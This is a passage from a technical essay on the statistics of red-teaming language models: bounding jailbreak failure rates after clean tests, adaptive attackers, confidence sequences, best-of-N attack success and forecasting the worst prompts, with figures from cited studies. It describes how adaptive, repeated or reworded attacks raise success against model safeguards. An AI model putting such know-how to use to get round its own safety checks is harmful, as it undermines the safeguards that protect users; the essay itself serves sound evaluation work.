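Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the range between independence and full dependence. In their model, each test fails with overall probability x, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The chance of n clean tests is

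(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1).

Suppose each test fails with probability x, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The tests are independent when λ equals x, and every test repeats the first result when λ is 100%. If x is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is 0.004% under independence, 0.6% when λ is 50%, 36% when λ is 90%, and 99% when λ is 100%. Salako and Zhao let an assessor state how likely positive or negative correlation is, then calculate the lowest confidence in the software consistent with those beliefs. They conclude that assuming independence can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic.

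In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, further tests without failures can eventually lower the assessor's confidence in the system, and a few failures sometimes leave the assessor more confident than none would.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 0.01% with independent trials, 9% to a rate of 1% with independent trials, and 1% to a rate of 1% with all trials sharing one outcome. After 1,000 clean trials, the assessor's confidence in the low rate rises from 90% to 98.8%. After 50,000 clean trials, it falls to 38%, because a system with the low rate would probably have failed by then, whereas trials that share one outcome would all be clean if the first was. A single failure among the 50,000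 would rule out a shared outcome and make the assessor almost certain of the low rate.

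## What changes when attackers learn from earlier attempts?

When an attacker studies each refusal before trying again, each attempt depends on all the earlier ones. A dependency graph would link every pair of attempts, so a campaign of 1,000 attempts would count as a single trial. The 0.30% bound for independent trials still holds, but only for the attempts the attacker made, not for attacks in general.

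### The conditional failure probability

Just before trial i, the attacker has seen all the earlier responses and chosen the next prompt. The conditional failure probability, pᵢ, is the probability that the model will fail on this trial, given everything that has happened so far. Nobody can observe pᵢ. The tester sees only the score Xᵢ, which is 0 or 1. If the attacker learns, pᵢ tends to rise during the campaign.

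Given the past, Xᵢ − pᵢ has a mean of zero no matter how the attacker chose the prompt. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next trial equals its current value. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are also a martingale, because the expected gain from the next round is zero however the gambler changes the stakes.

Hoeffding's proof used independence to turn the mean of a product into a product of means. With a martingale, we can take the trials one at a time instead, starting with the last. Given the first n − 1 trials, pₙ is a fixed number, and the mean of exp(t(pₙ − Xₙ)) is at most exp(t²/8), as before. The same step then applies to trial n − 1, and so on back to the first. Writing p̄ for the average of p₁ to pₙ, the result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality:

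Pr(p̄ − p̂ ≥ d) ≤ exp(−2nd²)

Hoeffding considered this extension in 1963 and Azuma explored it in 1967, according to *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018). The margin for 1,000 trials is still 3.87 percentage points. A common form of the inequality would double that margin because it lets each difference lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The version in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (2026) avoids this by using the length of the interval that each score can occupy, which is 1 here.

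### A clean campaign

For a clean result, a different martingale gives a much lower bound. Start with 1, and after each trial multiply by

(1 − Xᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ).

A failure multiplies the product by 0, so it stays at 0. A clean response has probability 1 − pᵢ and multiplies the product by 1/(1 − pᵢ), so the factor has a mean of 1 given the past. As *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes, a product of non-negative factors whose conditional means never exceed 1 is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value.

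Under Ville's inequality, from 1939, such a product has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ if it starts at 1. Markov's inequality gives the same bound only for a single moment fixed in advance. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* proves Ville's inequality by stopping the game as soon as the product reaches 1/δ. Stopping can't raise the product's mean above 1, so applying Markov's inequality to the stopped product gives the result.

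With δ = 0.05, the product stays below 20 in at least 95% of campaigns. In those campaigns, for as long as the record is clean,

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) > 0.05.

For a given average p̄, the left-hand side is largest when all the probabilities are equal, so it is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ. Therefore p̄ is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 0.30% for 1,000 trials. Because p̄ depends on how the campaign went, the precise guarantee is that at most 5% of campaigns will both be clean and have an average above 0.30%.

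### Why 0.30% and 2.95% can both be right

The worst-case bound for 100 independent prompts with ten responses each was 2.95%, about ten times the adaptive bound of 0.30%. The higher bound applies to new prompts, while the adaptive bound applies to the trials that took place. In the worst case, 2.95% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. A test with no failures then means that pᵢ was 0 on all 1,000 trials, so the 0.30% bound holds, but the next random prompt still has a 2.95% chance of failing.

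The product argument also gives 2.95% if we define each pᵢ before the tester draws the prompt. The first response to a random prompt then fails with probability μ. In this population, a prompt is safe if its first response is clean, so the other nine responses have pᵢ = 0. The product of the terms 1 − pᵢ is therefore (1 − μ)^100, which is above 0.05 only if μ is below 2.95%. The average of pᵢ over all 1,000 trials is only μ/10.

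Neither bound limits a better-informed attacker's chance of success on the next attempt. Suppose an attacker has no chance of success for 990 attempts, then finds an approach that works 25% of the time and tries it ten times. The model has a 5.6% chance of withstanding all ten. The average conditional failure probability over the 1,000 attempts is then 0.25%, well below the bound, but the next attempt has a 25% chance of success.

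Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to attack another model in three runs, rewarding it for each success. Tava also scored the attacker's first attempts at 26 harmful requests against an unchanged copy of the target. In two runs, the attacker succeeded on none of the 26 before training, which puts a 95% upper bound of 10.9% on its average success rate for those requests. After 24 training updates, it succeeded on 58% in one of these runs and 81% in the other. The bound applied only to the untrained attacker, even though the target stayed the same.

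### When the results decide when to stop

An ordinary bound assumes that the tester chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, trials are independent, and a tester hopes to show that the failure rate is lower. The tester computes the exact 95% bound after every trial and stops once the bound drops below 1%. This happens after 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. Each of these results has a probability of at most 5%, but the chance of stopping at one of them is about 11%, and it keeps growing if the tester continues. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks continuously will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

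Tava had a version of this problem. The decision to end training came after a checkpoint where all three runs had met the target for the study's main measure, a loss of variety in the attacks. Tava therefore calls its 95% intervals nominal.

Testing until the first failure makes the observed rate too high on average. If the first failure comes on trial T, the observed rate is 1/T, which averages 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. The bound for a clean record still holds, because Ville's inequality covers every point before the failure. A tester whose first failure comes on trial 1,001 can still bound the average failure probability over the first 1,000 trials at 0.30%.

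The guarantee no longer holds if a developer patches the model after each failure, restarts the trials and reports only the last run. If the patches leave the failure rate at 1%, each run has a 5% chance of reaching 299 trials without a failure. Within 14 runs, the developer has about an even chance of reporting a bound below 1%.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, that are all correct together with 95% probability. The guarantee therefore holds for the interval at the moment the tester stops, whatever the reason for stopping. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs them for the average of the conditional means of the trials so far, which for failure scores is p̄.

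The simplest construction comes from the proof of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. For any γ > 0 chosen in advance, the quantity

exp(γ × [sum of (pᵢ − Xᵢ)] − γ²t/8)

is a supermartingale, where t is the number of trials so far. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, use the same kind of process to check model rankings when attackers may cast false votes. By Ville's inequality it reaches 20 in at most 5% of campaigns, which gives a margin of ln(20)/(γt) + γ/8 at every t. Setting γ to 0.155 makes the margin at 1,000 trials equal to the ordinary 3.87 points. However, the margin can never fall below γ/8, or 1.9 points.

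Howard and colleagues also give formulas that keep shrinking. Adapted to an upper bound for 0-or-1 scores, one of them has the margin

0.85 √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) / t].

| Margin above the observed rate, in percentage points | Size fixed in advance | Sequence tuned to 1,000 trials | Sequence that keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials | 12.2 | 21.3 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 trials | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
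| 10,000 trials | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 trials | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The clean-record bound is valid at every moment, so it needs no wider margin. But it works like a gambler who bets everything on each response being clean, so a single failure leaves the gambler with nothing. A more cautious gambler could bet half their wealth each time, at odds that would be fair if the model failed with probability μ. A clean response then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + 0.5μ/(1 − μ), and a failure halves it. If the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, the tester can reject the hypothesis that the failure probability was at least μ on every trial. After 1,000 trials, this rules out a constant failure rate of 0.60% or more if there were no failures, and 0.73% or more if there was one.

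That conclusion is weaker than a bound on the average, because it holds if even one trial had a probability below μ. Khosravi and Huo distinguish the same two kinds of claim for leaderboards and observe that they are equivalent when the underlying rate is stable.

### An audit built on betting

Zhou and colleagues apply this betting method to audits in which the auditor decides what to test next. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup of inputs, draws a random input from it and scores the response. They test the hypothesis that the system's average score reaches a threshold in every subgroup above a minimum size, which was 5% of the population in their experiments.

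Suppose the threshold is 83% correct and the auditor bets that the true figure is 63%. A wrong response multiplies the evidence by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and a correct one by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. Four wrong responses in a row take the evidence past 20, and the auditor can reject the hypothesis at once. In a simulation, an auditor who already knew where the system was weak needed only 15 to 25 observations. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and an automated auditor with no access to the category labels learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

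The method assumes that scores are independent and identically distributed given the input, and that the auditor draws inputs from each subgroup in their natural proportions. The minimum subgroup size matters for red-teaming because dangerous prompts may make up much less than 5% of the population.

To pass a system, the auditor must run a second test and reject the hypothesis that their strategy will settle on a weak subgroup within a budget of m trials. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test's probability of rejecting this hypothesis before trial m can't exceed the test's error rate. A pass applies only to that particular audit, unless the strategy would eventually find any weak subgroup that exists. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness.

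### Choosing which strategy to report

A confidence sequence lets a tester choose when to stop, but it doesn't correct for choosing which result to publish. In the running example, each strategy has 200 trials without a failure, which puts the average failure rate over its 20 prompts below 1.5% with 95% confidence. If the rates were really 1.5% for all five strategies, each would have a 5% chance of a clean result, and at least one would be clean 22.6% of the time, so a tester who reported only the best result would be wrong more than 5% of the time. Dividing δ by five raises each bound to 2.3% and makes all five hold together with 95% probability, so the tester can then report any of them.

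Reporting the most successful attack creates the opposite bias. If 50 strategies each succeed 5% of the time and the tester tries each one 20 times, there is a 55% chance that at least one will succeed in at least 20% of its trials. Testing the chosen strategy on fresh trials removes the bias.

When δ is divided among candidates, the number of trials each one needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Khosravi and Huo mention a developer that privately tested 27 variants of a model. Bounding the failure rate at a small μ takes about 3.0/μ clean trials for a single variant, and about 6.3/μ for each variant when δ is divided among 27.

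If the number of candidates is open-ended, the tester can give the jth candidate a share 6/(π²j²) of δ. These shares add up to 1, and Jawad and colleagues use them in one of their methods. The tenth candidate's bound after 1,000 clean trials is then 0.81% instead of 0.30%. Dividing δ the same way would restore the guarantee for a developer who patches and restarts.

This is enough only if each candidate gets fresh trials. Jawad and colleagues also consider a search that generates new guardrail instructions based on how earlier ones performed on the same attacks. Their safeguard first calculates a bound from separate training data, then uses the protected attacks only to check it. If the check fails, the search receives a rounded estimate, and it must stop after too many failed checks.

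### One campaign or a hundred?

Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, and defines an independent replication as starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Kaur warns that counting each attempt as an independent trial would inflate the sample size n by the length of the campaign, in the evaluator's favour.

If all 100 attempts in a single campaign are unsuccessful, the upper bound on the average conditional failure probability over those attempts is 2.95%. It is far more useful to bound the chance that a new campaign by another operator from the same population would succeed at least once, but the single campaign only limits that chance to 95%. With 100 unsuccessful campaigns of 100 attempts each, the limit falls to 2.95%.

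Suppose 40% of operators would find a weakness within 100 attempts, and the others never would. A single campaign of 100 attempts would then fail 60% of the time, but 100 independent campaigns would almost never all fail. Kaur's rule is therefore right for claims about other attackers but too strict for claims about the attempts that took place, since all 100 of those count towards the adaptive bound.

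The length of each campaign also matters. A hundred campaigns of one attempt each would take no more attempts than a single long campaign and would also give a bound of 2.95%, but that bound would apply only to first attempts. In the two runs where Tava's untrained attacker never succeeded on the first attempt, it succeeded within eight attempts on 23% and 19% of the requests.

Clearing an attacker's memory doesn't by itself make campaigns independent. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests attackers that learn which method to try next, and resets them before each of five runs. Every run uses the same requests in a different order, so the spread between runs reflects the effect of order but not the choice of requests. Campaigns also aren't independent when operators share tips or run several campaigns each. If five operators each run 20 unsuccessful campaigns, the worst-case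 bound on a new operator's chance of success is 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 59 independent operators who all fail.

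## What can be said about the worst prompts and about repeated attempts?

Most of the bounds so far are on averages, such as the mean failure rate over prompts. An attacker who can resend a prompt many times cares about whether some prompts fail often, which the tail share T(τ) measures, and how likely a prompt is to fail at least once in N attempts, which is the best-of-N success rate. Both depend on how P varies between prompts as well as on its mean.

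### Bounding the tail from the mean and the correlation

P is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it directly:

T(τ) ≤ μ/τ

If μ is 1%, at most 2% of prompts fail at least half the time, and at most 10% fail at least a tenth of the time. A population reaches the first limit if 2% of its prompts fail exactly half the time and the rest never fail.

A tester who also knows ρ can calculate the variance of P, σ² = ρμ(1 − μ), and use Cantelli's inequality:

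T(τ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (τ − μ)²)

With μ = 1% and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.00198, and at most 0.8% of prompts fail at least half the time. In the worst case, 0.8% of prompts fail half the time and the others fail 0.6% of the time.

Cantelli's bound is the lower of the two only when ρ is below (τ − μ)/(1 − μ), which is about 0.49 here. Above that, its worst case would need prompts with negative failure rates. A better bound for high correlations uses the fact that P can't exceed 1. The quantity P + P(1 − P)/τ is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever P is between τ and 1, so its mean is at least T(τ). Since the mean of P(1 − P) is μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ),

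T(τ) ≤ μ + μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/τ.

For τ = 50%, this gives 1.2% at ρ = 0.9 and 1% at ρ = 1. The largest possible tail share therefore rises from 0.8% at ρ = 0.2 to 2% near ρ = 0.5, then falls. At very high correlations, nearly all the failures must come from prompts that almost always fail, and with a mean of 1% there can be only a few such prompts. A tester who is unsure of ρ therefore has to take the highest bound on the tail share over the whole plausible range of ρ, whereas for the bound on μ it was safe to assume a ρ that was too high.

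### What repeated samples reveal about the distribution

These bounds depend on μ and ρ, but a test with one response per prompt can estimate only μ, because populations with the same mean but different ρ produce data with the same distribution.

Each additional response per prompt makes it possible to estimate one more moment of P. The rth moment is the mean of P^r, which is the chance that r fresh responses to the same random prompt all fail. With m responses per prompt, the probability of any particular number of failures is the mean of a degree-m polynomial in P, so it depends only on the first m moments.

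To estimate the rth moment, suppose k of a prompt's m responses fail, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(m, r) ways to pick r of the responses, and in C(k, r) of them every response is a failure. Each pick has probability P^r of being all failures, so the ratio

C(k, r) / C(m, r)

has mean P^r. Averaging it over the prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the rth moment, for any r up to m.

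Suppose ten of the 1,000 trials in the running example fail. If all ten failures come from one prompt, the estimated second moment is 1%. This equals the estimated mean, as it would if every prompt either always failed or never failed. If five prompts fail twice each, each contributes 1/45 and the estimate is 0.11%. If the ten failures come from ten different prompts, the estimate is 0.

Very different tails can share the same first few moments. Two of the populations described earlier had μ = 1% and ρ = 0.5. In one, about 0.5% of prompts always fail and the others fail 0.5% of the time. In the other, about 2% of prompts fail half the time and the others never do. Because their first two moments match, a test with two responses per prompt can't distinguish them, however many prompts it uses. Yet the share of prompts that fail at least half the time is four times as high in the second population.

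Statisticians study this problem with coins of unknown bias. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) proves that for any number of tosses t, there are two distributions of bias that have the same first t moments but lie more than 1/(2t) apart, measured by how far probability has to move on average to turn one into the other. With ten tosses per coin, two populations can therefore be more than five percentage points apart and still produce the same distribution of results, however many coins the experimenter tosses.

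The best methods come close to this limit. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) picks the distribution of biases that makes the observed counts of heads most likely. According to *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024), this method's error is of order 1/t when t is at most about the logarithm of the number of coins. Using each coin's observed rate of heads as its bias gives an error of order 1/√t, plus a term that shrinks as the number of coins grows.

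Such guarantees are of little use for rare failures, though. Two populations that both have a mean of 1% are at most two percentage points apart on this measure, so an error of order 1/10 rules out nothing. If half a percent of prompts always failed, they would move the distribution by only half a percentage point. After a test with no failures, the maximum likelihood estimate is that no prompt ever fails.

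Assuming a smooth distribution doesn't remove the barrier. Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, find that when the number of trials per unit is small, a smooth density can't be fully identified, however many units are sampled. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for red-teaming, because a filter may give many prompts a failure rate of exactly zero.

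### The tail after a clean test

A clean test can't reveal the shape of the distribution, but it can limit the share of bad prompts. A prompt with P of at least τ gives m clean responses with probability at most (1 − τ)^m. A random prompt therefore produces at least one failure with probability at least T(τ) × [1 − (1 − τ)^m]. If K independently drawn prompts all come out clean, setting the chance of that result equal to δ gives the upper bound

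T(τ) ≤ (1 − δ^(1/K)) / (1 − (1 − τ)^m).

The numerator is the worst-case upper bound on the mean, which is 2.95% for 100 prompts. The denominator is the chance that a prompt with failure rate τ fails at least once in m responses. No smaller upper bound is valid at this confidence, because the bound is reached when some prompts fail at a rate of exactly τ and the rest never fail.

| 95% upper bound on the share of prompts with P at or above τ | τ = 50% | τ = 10% | τ = 1% |
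|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 response each | 5.9% | 29.5% | none |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 2.95% | 4.5% | 30.9% |
| 100 prompts, 100 responses each | 2.95% | 2.95% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.60% | 3.0% | 29.9% |

The first row comes from applying Markov's inequality to the 2.95% bound on the mean. The nine extra responses per prompt did not improve the bound on the mean, but they greatly improve the bound on the tail, especially for prompts that fail about a tenth of the time.

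For the same total number of trials, new prompts are still better than repeats. Ten responses to a bad prompt expose it with probability 1 − (1 − τ)^10, which is less than 10τ, so the last row is better than the second in every column. The advantage is fivefold at τ = 50% but almost disappears at τ = 1%, where ten responses to one prompt rarely contain more than one failure. Repeats make sense when writing a new prompt costs much more than sampling another response.

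All these figures assume independently drawn prompts. If trials that share a goal or a strategy may depend on each other in unknown ways, the running example has only five independent prompts. Its bounds are then 45% for τ = 50% and 69% for τ = 10%, and there is no bound for τ = 1%.

### Best-of-N success

For a given mean failure rate μ, the best-of-N success rate on a random prompt is highest when all prompts have the same failure rate and lowest when each prompt either always fails or never fails. This happens for the same reason that clustering makes clean results more common. With μ = 1% and N = 100, the best-of-N success rate can be anywhere from 1% to 63%. Knowing ρ narrows this range only slightly unless ρ is near 0 or 1.

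| Best-of-100 success rate when μ = 1% | Lowest possible | Beta distribution | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 4.8% | 12.7% | 55.3% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 2.0% | 5.1% | 39.7% |
| ρ = 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Correlation makes a test with no failures weaker evidence that μ is low, but at any given μ it makes repeated attempts on one prompt less likely to produce at least one failure.

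When the attacker makes as many attempts per prompt as the tester did, the two effects cancel. If a random prompt had less than a 97.05% chance of giving ten clean responses, 100 prompts would all come out clean less than 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, the best-of-10 success rate on a new prompt is at most 2.95%, whatever the correlation within prompts. The tail bounds for ten responses per prompt all follow from this inequality, so they hold simultaneously at every τ and the tester doesn't have to divide δ among them.

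A more persistent attacker can do better. For N of at least m, the chance that a prompt survives N attempts is its chance of surviving m attempts raised to the power N/m. That curve bends upwards, so the same argument bounds the best-of-N success rate at

1 − δ^(N/n).

In the running example, with independent prompts, the bound is 25.9% for N = 100 and 95% for N = 1,000. If the tester had sent each of the 100 prompts only once, the bound would be 95% at N = 100.

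Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give an example of how the mean can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate per attempt than another (about 15% versus 27%, according to their fitted distributions) but overtook it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the first method had succeeded on 93% of goals and the second on 75%, because the second's successes came from a narrower set of goals.

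When N is no larger than m, a tester can estimate the best-of-N success rate without assuming a shape for the distribution of failure rates across prompts. For a prompt with k failures in m responses, the estimate is the share of possible sets of N of those responses that include at least one failure, 1 − C(m − k, N)/C(m, N). Feng and colleagues credit this formula to a 2021 paper on code generation by Chen and colleagues. For larger N, the success rate depends on moments of the distribution that m responses per prompt can't identify, so any single forecast has to assume a shape.

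### Forecasting success from fewer attempts

How fast the best-of-N success rate approaches its ceiling depends on the most resistant prompts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive the two main patterns. Let q be the highest chance of a safe response that any prompt comes close to, and suppose the share of prompts within a small relative distance ε of q is proportional to ε^ν. For large N, the share of prompts that survive N attempts is then roughly proportional to

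q^N × N^(−ν).

If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, q is 1 and the surviving share follows a power law. With ν = 0.5, reducing that share to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts. If even the safest prompts fail 10% of the time, q is 0.9, and the share surviving 100 attempts is at most 0.9^100, which is less than 3 in 100,000. In the experiments, the surviving share stayed close to the power law for a stronger commercial model under attack, but fell much faster for the small model Llama-3.2-3B.

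Feng and colleagues assume that success rates follow a beta distribution across goals. That implies a power law, with the beta distribution's first parameter, α, as the exponent. Their forecast for N attempts starts from the share of goals that survived the n attempts actually made:

surviving share after N = (surviving share after n) × (n/N)^α

If 30% of goals survive 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 9.5% should survive 1,000.

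They tested this on 159 harmful goals with three attack methods, two target models and two judges, for 12 combinations in total. Each attempt used a newly generated prompt, so the failure rates here are per goal. They made 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true best-of-1,000 success rate, then forecast it from random subsets of 100 attempts. The average error across the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, which matches the paper's abstract, but its introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which took each goal's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points on average. Its forecasts were never too high, because it assigns a zero success rate to any goal with no successes in 100 attempts.

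The beta forecasts also tended to be too low, though by much less. Nine of the 12 were below the true rate, two were above and one was exact. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency and leave correcting it to future work.

Nine combinations passed a statistical check of the beta shape, one was marginal and two failed. Passing only weakly supports a long extrapolation, because the check covers only the range of the data. For example, a goal that breaks once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so it looks just like one that never breaks, but it will almost certainly break within 100,000 attempts. A beta distribution implies that every goal breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some goals are unbreakable, so the success rate levels off below 100%.

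The fitted distributions in those tests also imply single-attempt success rates between about 3% and 68%. If a test instead had no successes, the best-fitting beta distribution would put all its probability on a success rate of zero and forecast no success for any number of attempts N.

Their simulations do help with dividing a budget of attempts. With 10,000 attempts, they estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals. Making one attempt per goal is the best design for bounding the mean, but it can't be used to estimate α because it identifies only the mean.

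### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

The other end of the distribution matters to an attacker with many prompts. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and users later send 90,000 from the same population. By symmetry, there is about a 99% chance that the worst of the 91,000 is one the developer didn't test, whatever the distribution. The shape of the tail determines how bad that prompt is.

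Jones and colleagues extrapolate that shape from the worst prompts in the test. They convert each P to a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many random quantities, suggests that for a wide class of distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line in the far tail. This is called a Gumbel tail, after one of the three standard distributions for maxima. The method has three steps:

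1. Measure P for every test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and the logarithms of the shares of prompts above them.
3. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln P by a constant, where P is the failure rate of the worst prompt. If that rate is one in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000, the constant is 2/3. The forecast failure rate is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

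Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, a "failure" meant producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could compute from the model's word probabilities without sampling. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the results with those of a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, whereas their own method uses only the top ten.

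| | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst prompt: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Tail share: average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Any failure with one response per prompt: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell by about 0.7 powers of ten when the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts.

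A smaller experiment came closer to ordinary red-teaming. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure, and counted the responses that contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt's failure rate would exceed one half. Failures were more frequent in these cases, which makes them easier to forecast. The method also needs about ten prompts with measurable failure rates, so it doesn't work for a test with no failures, where every score would be minus infinity.

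Jones and colleagues' forecasts rest on the assumptions that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. The researchers never checked the forecasts beyond three orders of magnitude, though they expect the forecasts could extend further. They also gave no margins of error.

### Measuring rare failures on a single prompt

Importance sampling can estimate the small failure rates that such forecasts need. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful responses common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the altered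 model gives it once in five, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will contain that response, which adds up to about 0.05 failures in 500 samples, close to the correct rate of 0.01%.

The estimate is unbiased, and in their experiments it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They used it on 313 harmful requests, sent unmodified to five open models. With one response per request, generated by always picking the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The 74% figure depends heavily on the automated judge's accuracy, since a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once even if no response were harmful.

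Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimated failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was 0.02% for the original wording and 45% for the worst rewording. So a low failure rate for one prompt is poor evidence that close variants of it also have low rates.

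They also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst failure rates among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. The experiment therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but not forecasts for new requests.

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in a particular test. If the altered model hardly ever produces some kind of harmful response that the original model has, most tests won't include it, and the few that do will give it a very large weight. As with unlimited losses, Markov's inequality gives a lower bound on the true rate, but an upper bound requires a cap on the weights. If a tester knew that the altered model made every possible harmful response at least 100 times as likely, 1,000 clean samples from it would bound P at 0.003% instead of 0.30%. It is hard to see how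 anyone could verify that for every possible response. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which most outside testers don't have.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure, without finding an input that causes one. In its example, a harmful action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. The probability that all 20 are active is 10^(−40) if they are independent and 1% if they always occur together. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed dependence, as it did for software versions that vote on an output. In the organisation's experiments, these methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

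### Accurate forecasts or guaranteed bounds?

Forecasts can cover much rarer prompts than bounds can. With 1,000 clean prompts, no distribution-free 95% bound on a tail share can go below 0.30%, however many responses the tester samples per prompt. Jones and colleagues used tests of that size to forecast the failure rate of the worst prompt in 90,000. Both approaches require future prompts to come from the tested population, but a forecast also requires the tail to keep the same shape beyond the observed data. Forecasts were also too low more often than a valid 95% bound, which is too low in at most 5% of tests. About a third of the Gumbel forecasts for the worst prompt were too low, as were three quarters of the beta forecasts.

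These error rates matter less when a mistake does little harm. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the more frequent winner, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. An underestimate can be much more harmful when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, and a forecast with no margin of error is a weak basis for that decision.

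It may be possible to give a forecast a guarantee by treating each harmful behaviour as one observation. Suppose a developer forecasts the worst prompt for 19 behaviours, measures the true values, and notes the largest factor by which a forecast was too low. If a 20th behaviour is interchangeable with those 19, the symmetry argument used earlier for predicting a new group implies that its forecast will be too low by more than that factor with a probability of at most 5%. Jones and colleagues tested 19 substances, but their worst forecasts missed by so much that the factor would probably be in the thousands. It would also be hard to argue that a behaviour was interchangeable with the others if the developer had specially trained the model to avoid it.

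## Does the bound hold for attacks that were not sampled?

The 0.30% bound after 1,000 independent clean trials applies to the failure rate for attacks that arrive in the same proportions as in the test. Real attackers may choose prompts very differently from the tester.

### A clean test and a 99% failure rate

A numerical example illustrates Kaur's earlier point that a clean test alone puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model always fails on prompts in some set A and never fails on others. The tester draws a prompt from A once in 10,000 draws on average, so the mean failure rate in the test is 0.01%, and 1,000 trials have a 90% chance of producing no failures. The 0.30% bound on that mean is correct, but if 99% of real attacks use prompts from A, the model fails on 99% of real attacks.

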